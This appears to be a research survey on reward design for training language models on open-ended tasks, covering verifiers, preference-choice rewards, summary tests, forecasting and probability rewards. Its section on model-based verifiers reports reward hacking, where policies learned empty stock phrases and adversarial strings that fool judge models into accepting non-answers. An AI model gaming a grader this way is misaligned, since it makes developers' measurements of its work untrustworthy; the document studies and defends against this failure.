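Developers who can't check open-ended answers might hope that training a model on checkable questions also improves its open-ended answers. Comparisons between RLVR and RLHF usually can't show whether it does, because the two methods differ in both their prompts and their rewards. Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and rewards separately while training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model that had not been post-trained.

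Each run used 5,000 prompts. The prompts came from three sources: competition mathematics problems, web questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), and ordinary chat requests with no reference answer. A rule checked the mathematics answers, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model compared the web answers with reference answers. In other runs, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preferences scored the whole response without a reference answer. Every run used PPO with the same main settings.

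AlpacaEval has 805 everyday requests, and its score is adjusted for response length. Arena-Hard is a similar test with 500 harder prompts.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Rule | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Web | Model-based verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
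| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

All the trained models score within about two points of each other on MATH-500, but their AlpacaEval scores range from 29.9% to 61.2%. More checkable data does not seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with the same model-based verifier on 46 times as many web prompts, scores 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

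Yin and colleagues' results suggest that the prompts matter at least as much as the reward model for improvement on open-ended tasks, although they conclude that a reward model is required. With mathematics prompts, replacing the rule-based verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by 4.4 points. Keeping the reward model and switching from mathematics to chat prompts raised it by another 26.9 points. The experiment can't fully separate the two effects, because a verifier can't check responses to chat prompts that have no answer key.

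Training with verifiers also raised the AlpacaEval score far above the untrained model's 4.3%. Part of this gain probably came from learning to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the untrained model's responses hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after training on mathematics with the rule. The gain from verifiers was smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions and scored 20.8% on AlpacaEval before this training. The two verifiers raised its score to 23.3% and 23.0%, while chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 35.1%.

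The similar mathematics scores are harder to interpret. Training on the chat prompts worked nearly as well as training on competition problems, though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may recognize correct reasoning. Training may also have brought out ability the model already had, as random rewards did in other Qwen models. The study has no random-reward run that could distinguish these explanations. Reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% to about 20% with either kind of reward, so the improvement involved more than better formatting.

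A developer can use both rewards, but the order matters. Training with the rule-based reward on mathematics and then with the reward model on chat gave 83.2% on MATH-500 and 48.8% on AlpacaEval. In the opposite order, the mathematics training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%, so training on checkable questions can undo some of the gains from the reward model.

The experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might transfer more from mathematics to conversation. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 35.6% with the rule and 63.6% with chat prompts and the reward model. This 28-point gap was only slightly smaller than the 31-point gap for the 4B model.

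The runs were also short. Each took about three hours and sampled roughly 61,000 responses, about 1% of R1-Zero's total. The chat run's AlpacaEval score rose from 45.1% after 10 passes through the prompts to 61.2% after 15, so the size of its lead depends heavily on when training stopped. Training included no penalty for moving away from the original model, and longer runs could have reached the point where a rising reward no longer means better answers.

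The largest uncertainty is how to measure quality in open-ended conversation. Both tests used a language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, as the judge, and no people rated the responses. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also ranked the chat-trained model first but gave it only 21.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 8.9% and 11.4% for the models trained with verifiers. On Arena-Hard, the chat-trained model still led after scores were adjusted for length and formatting. But the judges may share some of the reward model's preferences, in which case part of the 61.2% comes from the policy learning to produce responses that such models score highly.

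## Turning open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions

A question about which of two essays is better can have an answer key, even though nobody can write one for an essay itself. Zhang and colleagues give the policy a prompt and two existing responses, one of which a preference dataset marks as better, and ask it to choose between them. A rule-based verifier then only has to check the letter the policy chose.

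### From a preference to an option letter

Each item starts as a prompt with a preferred response s⁺ and a rejected response s⁻. A program shuffles the two, labels them A and B, and inserts them into a template that asks the policy to act as an expert evaluator. The policy compares them and puts the letter of the better one in a box. The verifier computes

$$F(y,y^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the chosen option is } s^+ \\ 0 & \text{if the chosen option is } s^- \end{cases}$$

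where y is the policy's letter and y* is the letter that the shuffle gave to s⁺. Without the shuffle, the correct letter would always be the same, and the policy could earn every reward by repeating it.

One example in the paper asks how to prepare a cup of herb tea. Response A boils water in a saucepan, steeps the herbs for 10 minutes and strains them. Response B uses a teapot or infuser, steeps the herbs for 5 to 10 minutes and suggests adding honey. The policy concluded that A was better because it kept to the request, but then put B in the box for its final answer. If the dataset prefers B, the policy earns a reward of 1 even though it argued for A. The instructions may have caused the mistake, since they asked for a number in one place and a letter in another.

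### Why the responses became short

When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy only on these choices, its written responses stayed very short because a letter and a sentence or two of explanation were enough to earn the full reward. The published curve compares the length of its replies to choice questions with the length of replies to ordinary prompts from a run that used a reward model, so it doesn't show how much shorter the policy's essays became.

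Other rewards that check only the answer can have a similar effect. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) reports that responses to the increasing-subsequence problem described earlier quickly became shorter when the reward checked only the answer. Adding a format reward kept them about as long as before training, with similar accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to have the policy also write full responses to a small set of prompts and to score these with a reward model R:

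$$\mathbb{E}\,[F(y,y^*)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,[R(y \mid x)], \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

The second term used about 1,000 prompts, a 5% sample of a larger set. The method therefore relies less on a reward model but still uses one.

### Gains over a reward model

The researchers built about 20,000 multiple-choice questions from three preference datasets. They dropped questions that the model answered correctly more than 85% of the time, but kept those it always got wrong, some of which probably have a disputed or wrong answer key. In the baseline, the policy wrote responses to about 20,000 general prompts, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored them. The table gives averages over seven tests of conversation, creative writing and instruction following.

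| Base model | Before training | Reward model | Choices plus reward-model term | Gain over reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 | 3.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 | 0.50 |

The first two models had already learned to reason at length before answering, but the third had not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that already reasons well.

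The average gains come unevenly from the different tests. For the 14B reasoning model, nearly half of the gain comes from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 28.78 with the reward model to 39.41 with multiple-choice training. For the Llama model, about 80% of the gain comes from two instruction-following tests. On one, training with the reward model had lowered the score from 71.58 to 64.22, while multiple-choice training raised it slightly to 72.86. Much of the Llama model's gain therefore comes from avoiding the drop that occurred with the reward model, rather than from better writing.

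The small reward-model term also seems to matter a lot. In another run with the 14B model, the researchers kept the choice questions but drew the 1,000 reward-model prompts from those questions instead of the general set. The average fell from 40.76 to 35.60, a larger change than the 3.29-point gain over the baseline. Using a reward model on prompts from the same source gave 33.85, so the advantage with matched prompts was 1.75 points. The published tables include no run with only the choice questions or only the 1,000 prompts, so they don't show how much each part contributes.

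Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the preference data would have helped as much in a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without sampling new responses from the policy. Trained on the same pairs, the 14B model averaged 33.77, about a point above its starting score and seven points below the 40.76. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result to DPO's use of responses that the policy did not generate. But the DPO run also lacked the general prompts and the reward model. The gap is 1.83 points when DPO is compared with the run that drew all its prompts from the preference data.

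### A preference as an answer key

The verifier checks the letter almost without error, but the answer key records somebody's preference. Suppose 60% of readers prefer response A and the dataset contains one reader's verdict. The key will then be B 40% of the time. The program compares the letters perfectly, but errors in the data, relative to the majority view, reduce Youden's index to only 0.2.

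A single letter also cannot record how strong a preference is. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) objects that treating preferences as verifiable rewards ignores their relative and probabilistic nature. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to fit reward models, the chance that readers prefer A to B is

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

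where r is the quality score of each response. A 60–40 split corresponds to a difference in score of 0.41, and a 95–5 split to 2.94. With the right-or-wrong reward, the best policy gives the same confident answer in both cases.

The objection also applies to reward models, because they learn from the same fallible labels. A policy trained against a reward model can also write strange new text that the reward model overrates. Fixed choices avoid this problem because the policy can only pick between two existing texts, though it can still learn a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer response.

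### Whether learning to judge improves writing

Most of the training in this method rewards judging, so writing improves only if skill at judging transfers to it. The best evidence of such transfer comes from mathematics and code. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge whether their own solutions were right. A rule supplied the correct verdicts, and half of the solutions in each batch were correct, so a model that always gave the same verdict would be right only half the time. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

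| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Training to judge solutions prepared models for solving problems about as well as training to solve them did. Training to solve did not reliably improve judging. It raised the 7B model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions by 4.4 points but lowered the 3B model's by 4.6.

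The main results omit the untrained models' averages, which makes this comparison less impressive. In a separate test of the 1.5B model, Chen and colleagues took the most common of many answers to each MATH-500 problem. The model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve, and 55.2% after training to judge. Both gains are small, and random rewards have also improved some Qwen models on mathematics. The shorter solutions save computation, but a tendency to write less would be a drawback in an essay.

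*Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar transfer for programming. In training, each model ranked groups of four of its own earlier programs, at least one of which passed all the tests and at least one of which failed. The reward was the share of correct–incorrect pairs it ordered correctly. Although the models were never rewarded for writing a correct program, Qwen3-30B-Thinking's first-attempt success rate rose from 65.4% to 68.5% on 131 contest problems. Three other models gained between 1.4 and 3.3 points.

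The form of the judging task made a difference. Supervised training on correct rankings made the 30B model a better judge but left its programming score at 65.4%. When the model was rewarded only for putting a correct program first, its programming score stayed around 65–66%. Jiao and colleagues suggest that ranking conveys more information. Ranking two correct and two incorrect programs provides four comparisons, while each of Zhang and colleagues' questions provides one.

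In both experiments, the policy judged its own attempts against objective labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues' policy judged other writers' responses against preferences. Jiao and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where execution can supply the labels, and mention that it doesn't cover open-ended writing.

Direct evidence from writing is less encouraging, though it concerns whether changes in writing carry over to judging, rather than the reverse. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that post-training made models' stories more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges, so writing and judging can change separately. A judgment between two texts can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. One fine-tuned model preferred an intact story to a scrambled one 88% of the time when asked which was "better", but only 13% of the time when asked which was "more creative",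 because it then tended to choose by position. No judge in the study reliably noticed when a story answered a different prompt.

*URPO* (2025) connects judging and writing more directly. One model learns from preference data to rank responses, then scores its own open-ended responses within the same training run. These scores reward its writing, but they come from the model's judgment rather than an answer key.

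### Filling in missing passages

Existing text can also supply an answer key, so nobody has to judge which answer is better. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 hide several consecutive reasoning steps in a proof, textbook answer or program, and write plausible but wrong replacements. The model being trained sees the rest of the text and chooses which option belongs in the gap. In one chemistry question, the correct option is the equation for ammonia reacting with water, and the wrong options are similar equations with the wrong products. The researchers made more than 700,000 such questions, many from material that developers had left out of RLVR because they couldn't check it.

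In another version of the task, the policy wrote the missing steps itself and a model judge compared them with the original. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already undergone long reinforcement learning, often ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from scratch. It failed every attempt on more than 83% of the mathematics items, which made those items useless for training. With three multiple-choice options, most items were too easy because the policy could eliminate the wrong options. With nine, it answered more than 70% of the items correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

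Lu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on ordinary checkable problems until progress stalled. Further training on the same data lowered its mathematics average from 71.65% to 70.36%, while adding the new questions raised it to 73.83%. Its GPQA score fell from 64.39% to 62.87% with the same data and rose to 66.79% with the new questions. The run with the new questions was longer (270 steps versus 156), but the 1.5-billion-parameter model also improved more with them for the same computing time, gaining 3.48 points on science versus 0.13 without them.

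Most of the mathematics and programming tests required the model to produce an answer, so practice in choosing answers did carry over to producing them. But a program could still check the answers on these tests. The experiment shows that long, uncheckable texts can serve as training material for checkable problems, but it doesn't show that the model learns to write better explanations. The answer key also has weaknesses. The source may contain a mistake, a distractor may also be valid, and the policy may learn to tell original text from GPT-5's imitations.

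### Questions that test a summary

A summary has many acceptable versions, but a developer can test whether it contains what a reader needs. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to read a scientific paper in pieces and keep a running summary of at most 500 tokens. A second model, whose parameters stayed fixed, then answered five multiple-choice questions about the paper from the summary alone. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "insufficient information". A correct answer scored 1, choosing the fifth option scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −1/3 to offset blind guessing.

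On 338 new papers, summaries from the untrained model scored 31.3%. Training with the question reward alone raised the score to 54.4%, and the full method raised it to 66.4%. The second model abstained on 68.1%, 43.7% and 32.0% of questions, respectively, which implies that it was right about 98% of the time when it answered. Almost all the difference in scores therefore came from how much relevant information the summaries contained.

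The full method also scores each intermediate summary, because the final result gives little information about which earlier update lost an important fact. One reward measures how much the summary helps a separate model predict the correct answers. Alone, it could encourage plausible but invented details that point to the right option, so a second reward favors text that the previous summary and the newly read passage support. Adding the first reward without the second gave 51.5%, less than the question reward gave alone.

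Invention was rare on scientific papers, where at most about 1% of claims contradicted the source in any reinforcement learning run. It was more common when the same method was used to keep notes on conversations. After training with only the task reward, which was a rating of the final notes, 7.0% of claims contradicted the source, compared with 4.3% with the full method.

A summary can be accurate and still be better suited to answering the questions than to helping a reader. Two of the methods that Jeong and colleagues tested scored similarly on the questions, at 54.4% and 52.9%. But when GPT-4.1 compared each method's summaries with the untrained model's, it judged the first method's more useful 62.5% of the time and the second's 80.1% of the time.

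Other projects use predictions in place of exam questions. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) rewards a summary of someone's past answers according to how well a second model can use it to reproduce those answers or predict others. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a similar reward for user profiles, based on the probability of the correct prediction. It found that the policy learned to keep only the most decisive details, so the summaries concentrated on users' activity and left out most information from other sources.

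### Forecasts settled by events

For a question such as "Will the central bank raise interest rates in March?", the answer key eventually arrives from the world. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a 14-billion-parameter model to state a probability p for such events. Once the outcome y is known (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), the reward is

$$R = -(p-y)^2$$

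This reward is the negative of the Brier score, so it favors honest probabilities, as Damani and colleagues' calibration reward does. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a model that always answers 50% gets a reward of −0.25.

The 2025 experiments tested two rewards for an unreadable forecast, −1 and −0.25, the second being the same as for a forecast of 50%. With −0.25, an honest forecaster never gains by giving an unreadable answer, but an overconfident one can. If it says 90% about events that happen half the time, it loses 0.41 on average, which is more than the 0.25 it would lose for an unreadable answer. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that adding a penalty only for invalid outputs doesn't change which forecasts are best, provided that the scoring rule itself rewards honest probabilities.

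Forecasts can also be short answers, such as a name. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) has the model give an answer and a confidence p, with a reward of −(1 − p)² if the answer is right and −1 − p² if it is wrong. This is Damani and colleagues' calibration reward minus 1, so it produces the same advantages in GRPO.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites moderate early gains of 5–10% in the Brier score, but warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Repeated questions could cause this. An event with a 70% chance still either happens or doesn't, so if the same question returns with the same outcome, the policy gets the most reward by memorizing that outcome.

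Past events may also have appeared in the model's pretraining data, a problem that *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) raises. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains on live questions and waits for the results. Its developers trained an agent for eight consecutive days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. The agent's predictions improved.

A forecast can be checked against what actually happens, without relying on a judge's taste, but this checks only the prediction. An analyst's report might explain a central bank's options clearly and still end with an unlucky prediction, and the reward doesn't depend on the explanation.

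## Scoring free text against a reference answer

A developer who wants to reward the analyst's explanation itself can have an expert write a good one, then score the policy's version against it. Exact matching doesn't work here, so researchers have tried three alternatives. They have a second model judge whether the two answers mean the same thing, compute the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after its reasoning, or measure how much wording the two texts share.

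### Verifiers that judge equivalence

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained a model-based verifier for school mathematics and for college exam questions in at least 48 subjects. They turned the multiple-choice exam questions into free-answer questions by removing the wrong options. Only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the exam questions had a single-term answer that a rule could check.

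The verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the last line of a response, and must reply yes or no. Large models mostly give the same verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was above 0.86 between Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o on both kinds of question. Running a 72-billion-parameter model throughout training takes a lot of compute, so Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 verdicts from the Qwen model.

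A verifier's verdict is itself a token with a probability, so a developer can use that probability as a *soft score* between 0 and 1. If 1 stands for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \pi_\phi(1 \mid x, y^*, y) & \text{if the verdict is 1} \\ 1-\pi_\phi(0 \mid x, y^*, y) & \text{if the verdict is 0} \end{cases}$$

where π_φ is the verifier, x is the question, y* is the reference answer and y is the last line of the response. If the verifier gives 70% to "correct" and 30% to "wrong", the response scores 0.7 whichever verdict comes out. A sampled right-or-wrong verdict would also be worth 0.7 on average, but any single response would get either 1 or 0. The soft score therefore removes some chance from the reward.

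The idea of scoring answers with a language model predates its use in RLVR. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trains a model to judge whether a solution is correct without a reference answer, and uses the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the score. Selecting the best of several solutions with a version that reasoned before its verdict raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

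Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with each kind of reward and with three training algorithms. On the college questions, the model scored 15.0% before training and 23.1% after supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers.

| Reward | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, right or wrong | 24.2% | 25.0% | 26.3% |
| Rule, share of words in common | 20.3% | 21.4% | 16.6% |
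| 7B verifier, right or wrong | 27.3% | 29.1% | 28.1% |
| 7B verifier, soft score | 31.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |

The verifier beat both rules with all three algorithms, but soft scores clearly helped with only two. When the 72B model supplied the reward, soft scores raised results by 3.7 and 2.2 points with those two algorithms and lowered them by 1.5 points with REINFORCE++. On mathematics, the two kinds of score gave results within a point of each other, probably because the verifier assigned very high confidence to most verdicts.

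The same 72B model graded answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from answers that suit the way it grades. Its close agreement with GPT-4o makes a large effect less likely.

More training widened the gap. As the number of questions rose from 20,000 to 100,000, the policy trained with the 7B verifier improved from 30.8% to 35.0% on the college questions, while the policy trained with the rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. This contradicts the view that rules hold up better over long runs, but the decline is evidence against this particular rule more than against rules in general. The rule accepted any response that contained the reference answer, and a policy can satisfy it by mentioning many possible answers.

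*General-Reasoner* (2025) takes a similar approach to questions gathered from the web, using a verifier that writes out its reasoning before judging an answer. The verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model fine-tuned on examples from Google's Gemini 2.0, and Yin and colleagues later used it for their web questions. The reward also includes a penalty of up to 0.5 when the answer's length differs from the reference answer's, which discourages the policy from adding other candidates to a correct answer.

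### Accepting answers with no content

Unlike rules, model-based verifiers tend to accept responses they should reject. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which most of the responses that verifiers disagreed about were wrong. Some verifiers, such as the one Huang and colleagues fine-tuned, even accept responses that contain no answer.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this failure when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to stock phrases of fewer than 30 tokens that announced a solution without giving one. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them even though its prompt contained the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that by the end, 94.26% of the policy's outputs were the same phrase.

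The researchers then submitted ten empty responses of this kind, some of them a single symbol, to several verifiers on five sets of questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Verifiers trained for the job did better, but still accepted some empty responses on certain question sets. Su and colleagues' 7B verifier accepted almost none on the college questions it was built for, but accepted one of the ten on 11.5% of the questions in another general set. *General-Reasoner*'s verifier accepted one of the ten on 66.8% of MATH problems.

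Larger verifiers were often more vulnerable, and neither reasoning before the verdict nor taking a majority vote helped reliably. Removing the question from the verifier's prompt reduced the problem substantially, but the verifier sometimes needs the question to judge an answer. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) point out in *AutoVerifier* that whether 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π count as equivalent can depend on the question and on how strictly it is marked. Their remedy records a verifier's recurring errors as written rules and adopts a rule only if replaying earlier cases reveals no new mistakes.

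*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* trained new verifiers with 7 and 32 billion parameters to be harder to fool by adding 20,000 examples to Su and colleagues' 160,000. Each added example was the first sentence of a generated solution, which usually just restates the task, labeled wrong. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data, yet the new verifiers accepted them only about 0.1% of the time on average. The 7B version did not become too strict, since its kappa with human judgments on 500 responses was 0.90.

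Gupta and Joshi note that the researchers tested this repair only on fixed responses. A policy in training can keep searching for new ones. In experiments the survey describes, Li, Wu and Liu searched a judge's own likely outputs for short strings that flip its verdict. Some of these strings fooled judges more than 90% of the time on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions to a response worked less often, at most 23% of the time on judges based on Qwen and Gemma and 27.5% to 58% of the time on those based on Llama.

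Li, Wu and Liu also ran training experiments, in which five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the policy settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. Fine-tuning the judge on the strings already found cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses seen across two datasets. But a new search found other strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Fine-tuning evidently protects a judge against the strings a developer knows about, but a policy trained for long enough may find others.

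### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A developer can avoid these attacks by removing the verifier. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning, and the program then inserts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer at that point, so the program doesn't have to extract or compare answers.

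When only one text counts as correct, this reward has the same expected value as an exact match:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{y}\pi(y \mid x,z)\,\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(y^* \mid x,z)\big]$$

The sum runs over every answer y that the policy might generate after the reasoning z. Every term except the one for y* is zero, so the sum equals the probability of y*. An exact-match program estimates that probability by sampling one answer and checking it, while VeriFree computes it directly.

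Suppose half of the policy's attempts at the train question contain sound reasoning and half contain flawed reasoning. The policy then writes "90" with probability 0.8 after sound reasoning and 0.1 after flawed reasoning. The exact-match reward and VeriFree's reward both average 0.45. The exact-match reward has a variance of 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25, because the policy sometimes writes a wrong answer after sound reasoning or the right answer after flawed reasoning. VeriFree's reward is 0.8 for any sound reasoning and 0.1 for any flawed reasoning, so its variance is only about 0.12. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of the training updates is never higher with VeriFree than with exact matching.

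Each VeriFree update has two parts. The first makes a piece of reasoning more likely if it led to a higher probability of y* than the other attempts did. The second trains the policy to write y* after its reasoning, with a weight equal to that probability. Two earlier methods used a fixed weight of 1 for the second part. If the policy's reasoning concluded that 7 apples were left and the reference answer was 6, those methods trained it at full weight to write "6" anyway. VeriFree gives this example very little weight because "6" is unlikely after that reasoning.

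Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 web questions and compared VeriFree with *General-Reasoner*'s verifier. The table gives the MMLU-Pro scores.

| Model | Before training | Model-based verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

VeriFree performs about as well as the verifier-based reward and doesn't need a second model in memory. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier's verdicts, because the verifier-based reward also included penalties for format and length. The tests were also multiple-choice, so they measured reasoning and knowledge and had no free-text answers to grade.

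The training questions all had reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. If the policy assigns every token a probability of 0.9, a seven-token answer has a probability of 0.48, a 50-token answer 0.005 and a 200-token answer less than one in a billion. One unexpected word can also cut the reward by a factor of a hundred.

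Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replaced the product with an average:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i} p_i, \qquad \hat r = \mathrm{clip}(r-r',\,0,\,1)$$

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th token of the reference answer after the policy's reasoning, and r′ is the same average without the reasoning. Changing the first of three token probabilities from 0.01 to 0.05, with the others at 0.7 and 0.9, multiplies their product by five but raises their average only from 0.54 to 0.55.

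Subtracting r′ credits the reasoning only for how much more likely it makes the reference answer. In GRPO, the subtraction by itself has no effect, because r′ is the same for every response to a question. Clipping the difference does change training, because all reasoning that makes the reference answer less likely then gets a reward of 0. Yu and colleagues also drop questions on which the rewards hardly vary.

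With these changes, Qwen2.5-7B's average on seven tests of general and mathematical reasoning rose from 40.9% to 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based reward. The lead over the rule-based reward was larger for Llama-3.1-8B (42.3% against 38.5%) and smaller for Gemma2-2B (26.0% against 25.3%). Using the product instead of averaging lowered Qwen's score on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%, below its score before training.

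Yu and colleagues also compared rewards with human verdicts on 100 questions. They measured how often a correct response gets a higher reward than a wrong one, counting ties as half. For a verifier that returns only 1 or 0, this share is (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's index. On general questions, the share was 0.61 for a rule (J about 0.22) and 0.69 for *General-Reasoner*'s verifier (J about 0.38). Gupta and Joshi put the share for the probability reward at about 0.90. On mathematics, the rule already reached 0.95.

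A lead that large in ranking should have produced a training gain of more than one point over the rule. Results differ between papers by more than one point. Yu and colleagues found that RLPR scored 4.2 points higher than VeriFree on average, but they had to rerun VeriFree on a different base model and found it sensitive to prompt wording. The released 7B General-Reasoner model scored 58.7% on MMLU-Pro in Zhou and colleagues' tests and 55.4% in Yu and colleagues' tests. The latter used a random sample of 1,000 questions and different settings.

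### Why correct paraphrases lose credit

The proof that VeriFree is equivalent to exact matching assumes that only one text is correct. Suppose the reference answer is "an hour and a half" and the policy, after sound reasoning in minutes, would write "90 minutes" nine times out of ten. VeriFree gives that reasoning a reward of at most 0.1, and gives more to reasoning in hours that is no better. The second part of the update teaches the policy to use the reference's wording, so this penalty shrinks as the policy learns the style of the answer key. That style is easy to learn when answers are short and consistently written.

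Averaging the token probabilities softens the penalty but can rank the responses in the wrong order. Suppose each word is one token. After the sound reasoning in minutes, the policy might give the five words of "an hour and a half" probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, because the phrase is predictable once it has begun. The average is 0.73. After flawed reasoning that ends at an hour and a quarter, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.05, for an average of 0.75. The flawed reasoning scores higher because it disagrees with the reference only on "half", the word that determines whether the answer is correct. Multiplying the probabilities would rank the two correctly, with 0.06 for the sound reasoning and 0.04 for the flawed reasoning.

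Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 paper, *DARL*, for evidence that probability rewards give correct paraphrases too little credit. Zhou and colleagues tested a partial remedy by adding other correct forms of each answer to a set of mathematics problems. The additions improved the results only slightly, but mathematical answers vary less in form than explanations do.

Neither method uses the policy's written answer to compute the reward. In *RLPR*, the update still reinforces the whole response, including that answer. A response with good reasoning but a wrong final number can therefore earn a high reward, and the update then makes both the reasoning and the wrong number more likely.

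### Counting shared phrases

Overlap rewards do read the policy's text, though only as a string of words. Researchers in machine translation have long used a measure called *BLEU*, which compares runs of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP}=\min\!\big(1,\ e^{\,1-r/c}\big)$$

Here p_n is the share of the response's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and c and r are the lengths of the response and the reference. The factor BP lowers the score of responses that are shorter than the reference.

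If the reference answer is "The journey takes an hour and a half", the wrong answer "The journey takes an hour and a quarter" scores 0.84, because it shares 7 of its 8 words, 6 of its 7 pairs of consecutive words, 5 of its 6 triples and 4 of its 5 runs of four with the reference. The correct answer "The journey takes an hour and thirty minutes" scores 0.68. "The journey takes ninety minutes" is also correct, but it scores 0 unless the program smooths the counts, because it shares no run of four words with the reference.

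*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless found that BLEU works fairly well on whole responses to everyday requests. The paper used about 900 pairs of responses that users of the website Chatbot Arena had compared, and scored them against reference responses written by language models. With five references per request, users preferred the response with the higher BLEU score 74.2% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with users 76.7% of the time, and the paper gives both 75.6% and 77.6% for a larger one. Always choosing the longer response matched users' preferences 65.1% of the time.

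In a long response, a single misleading word affects the score less, and phrases shared with the reference can reflect shared facts and layout. Agreement depends heavily on the quality of the reference. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than 72% agreement, while one from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where equal expressions can be written differently.

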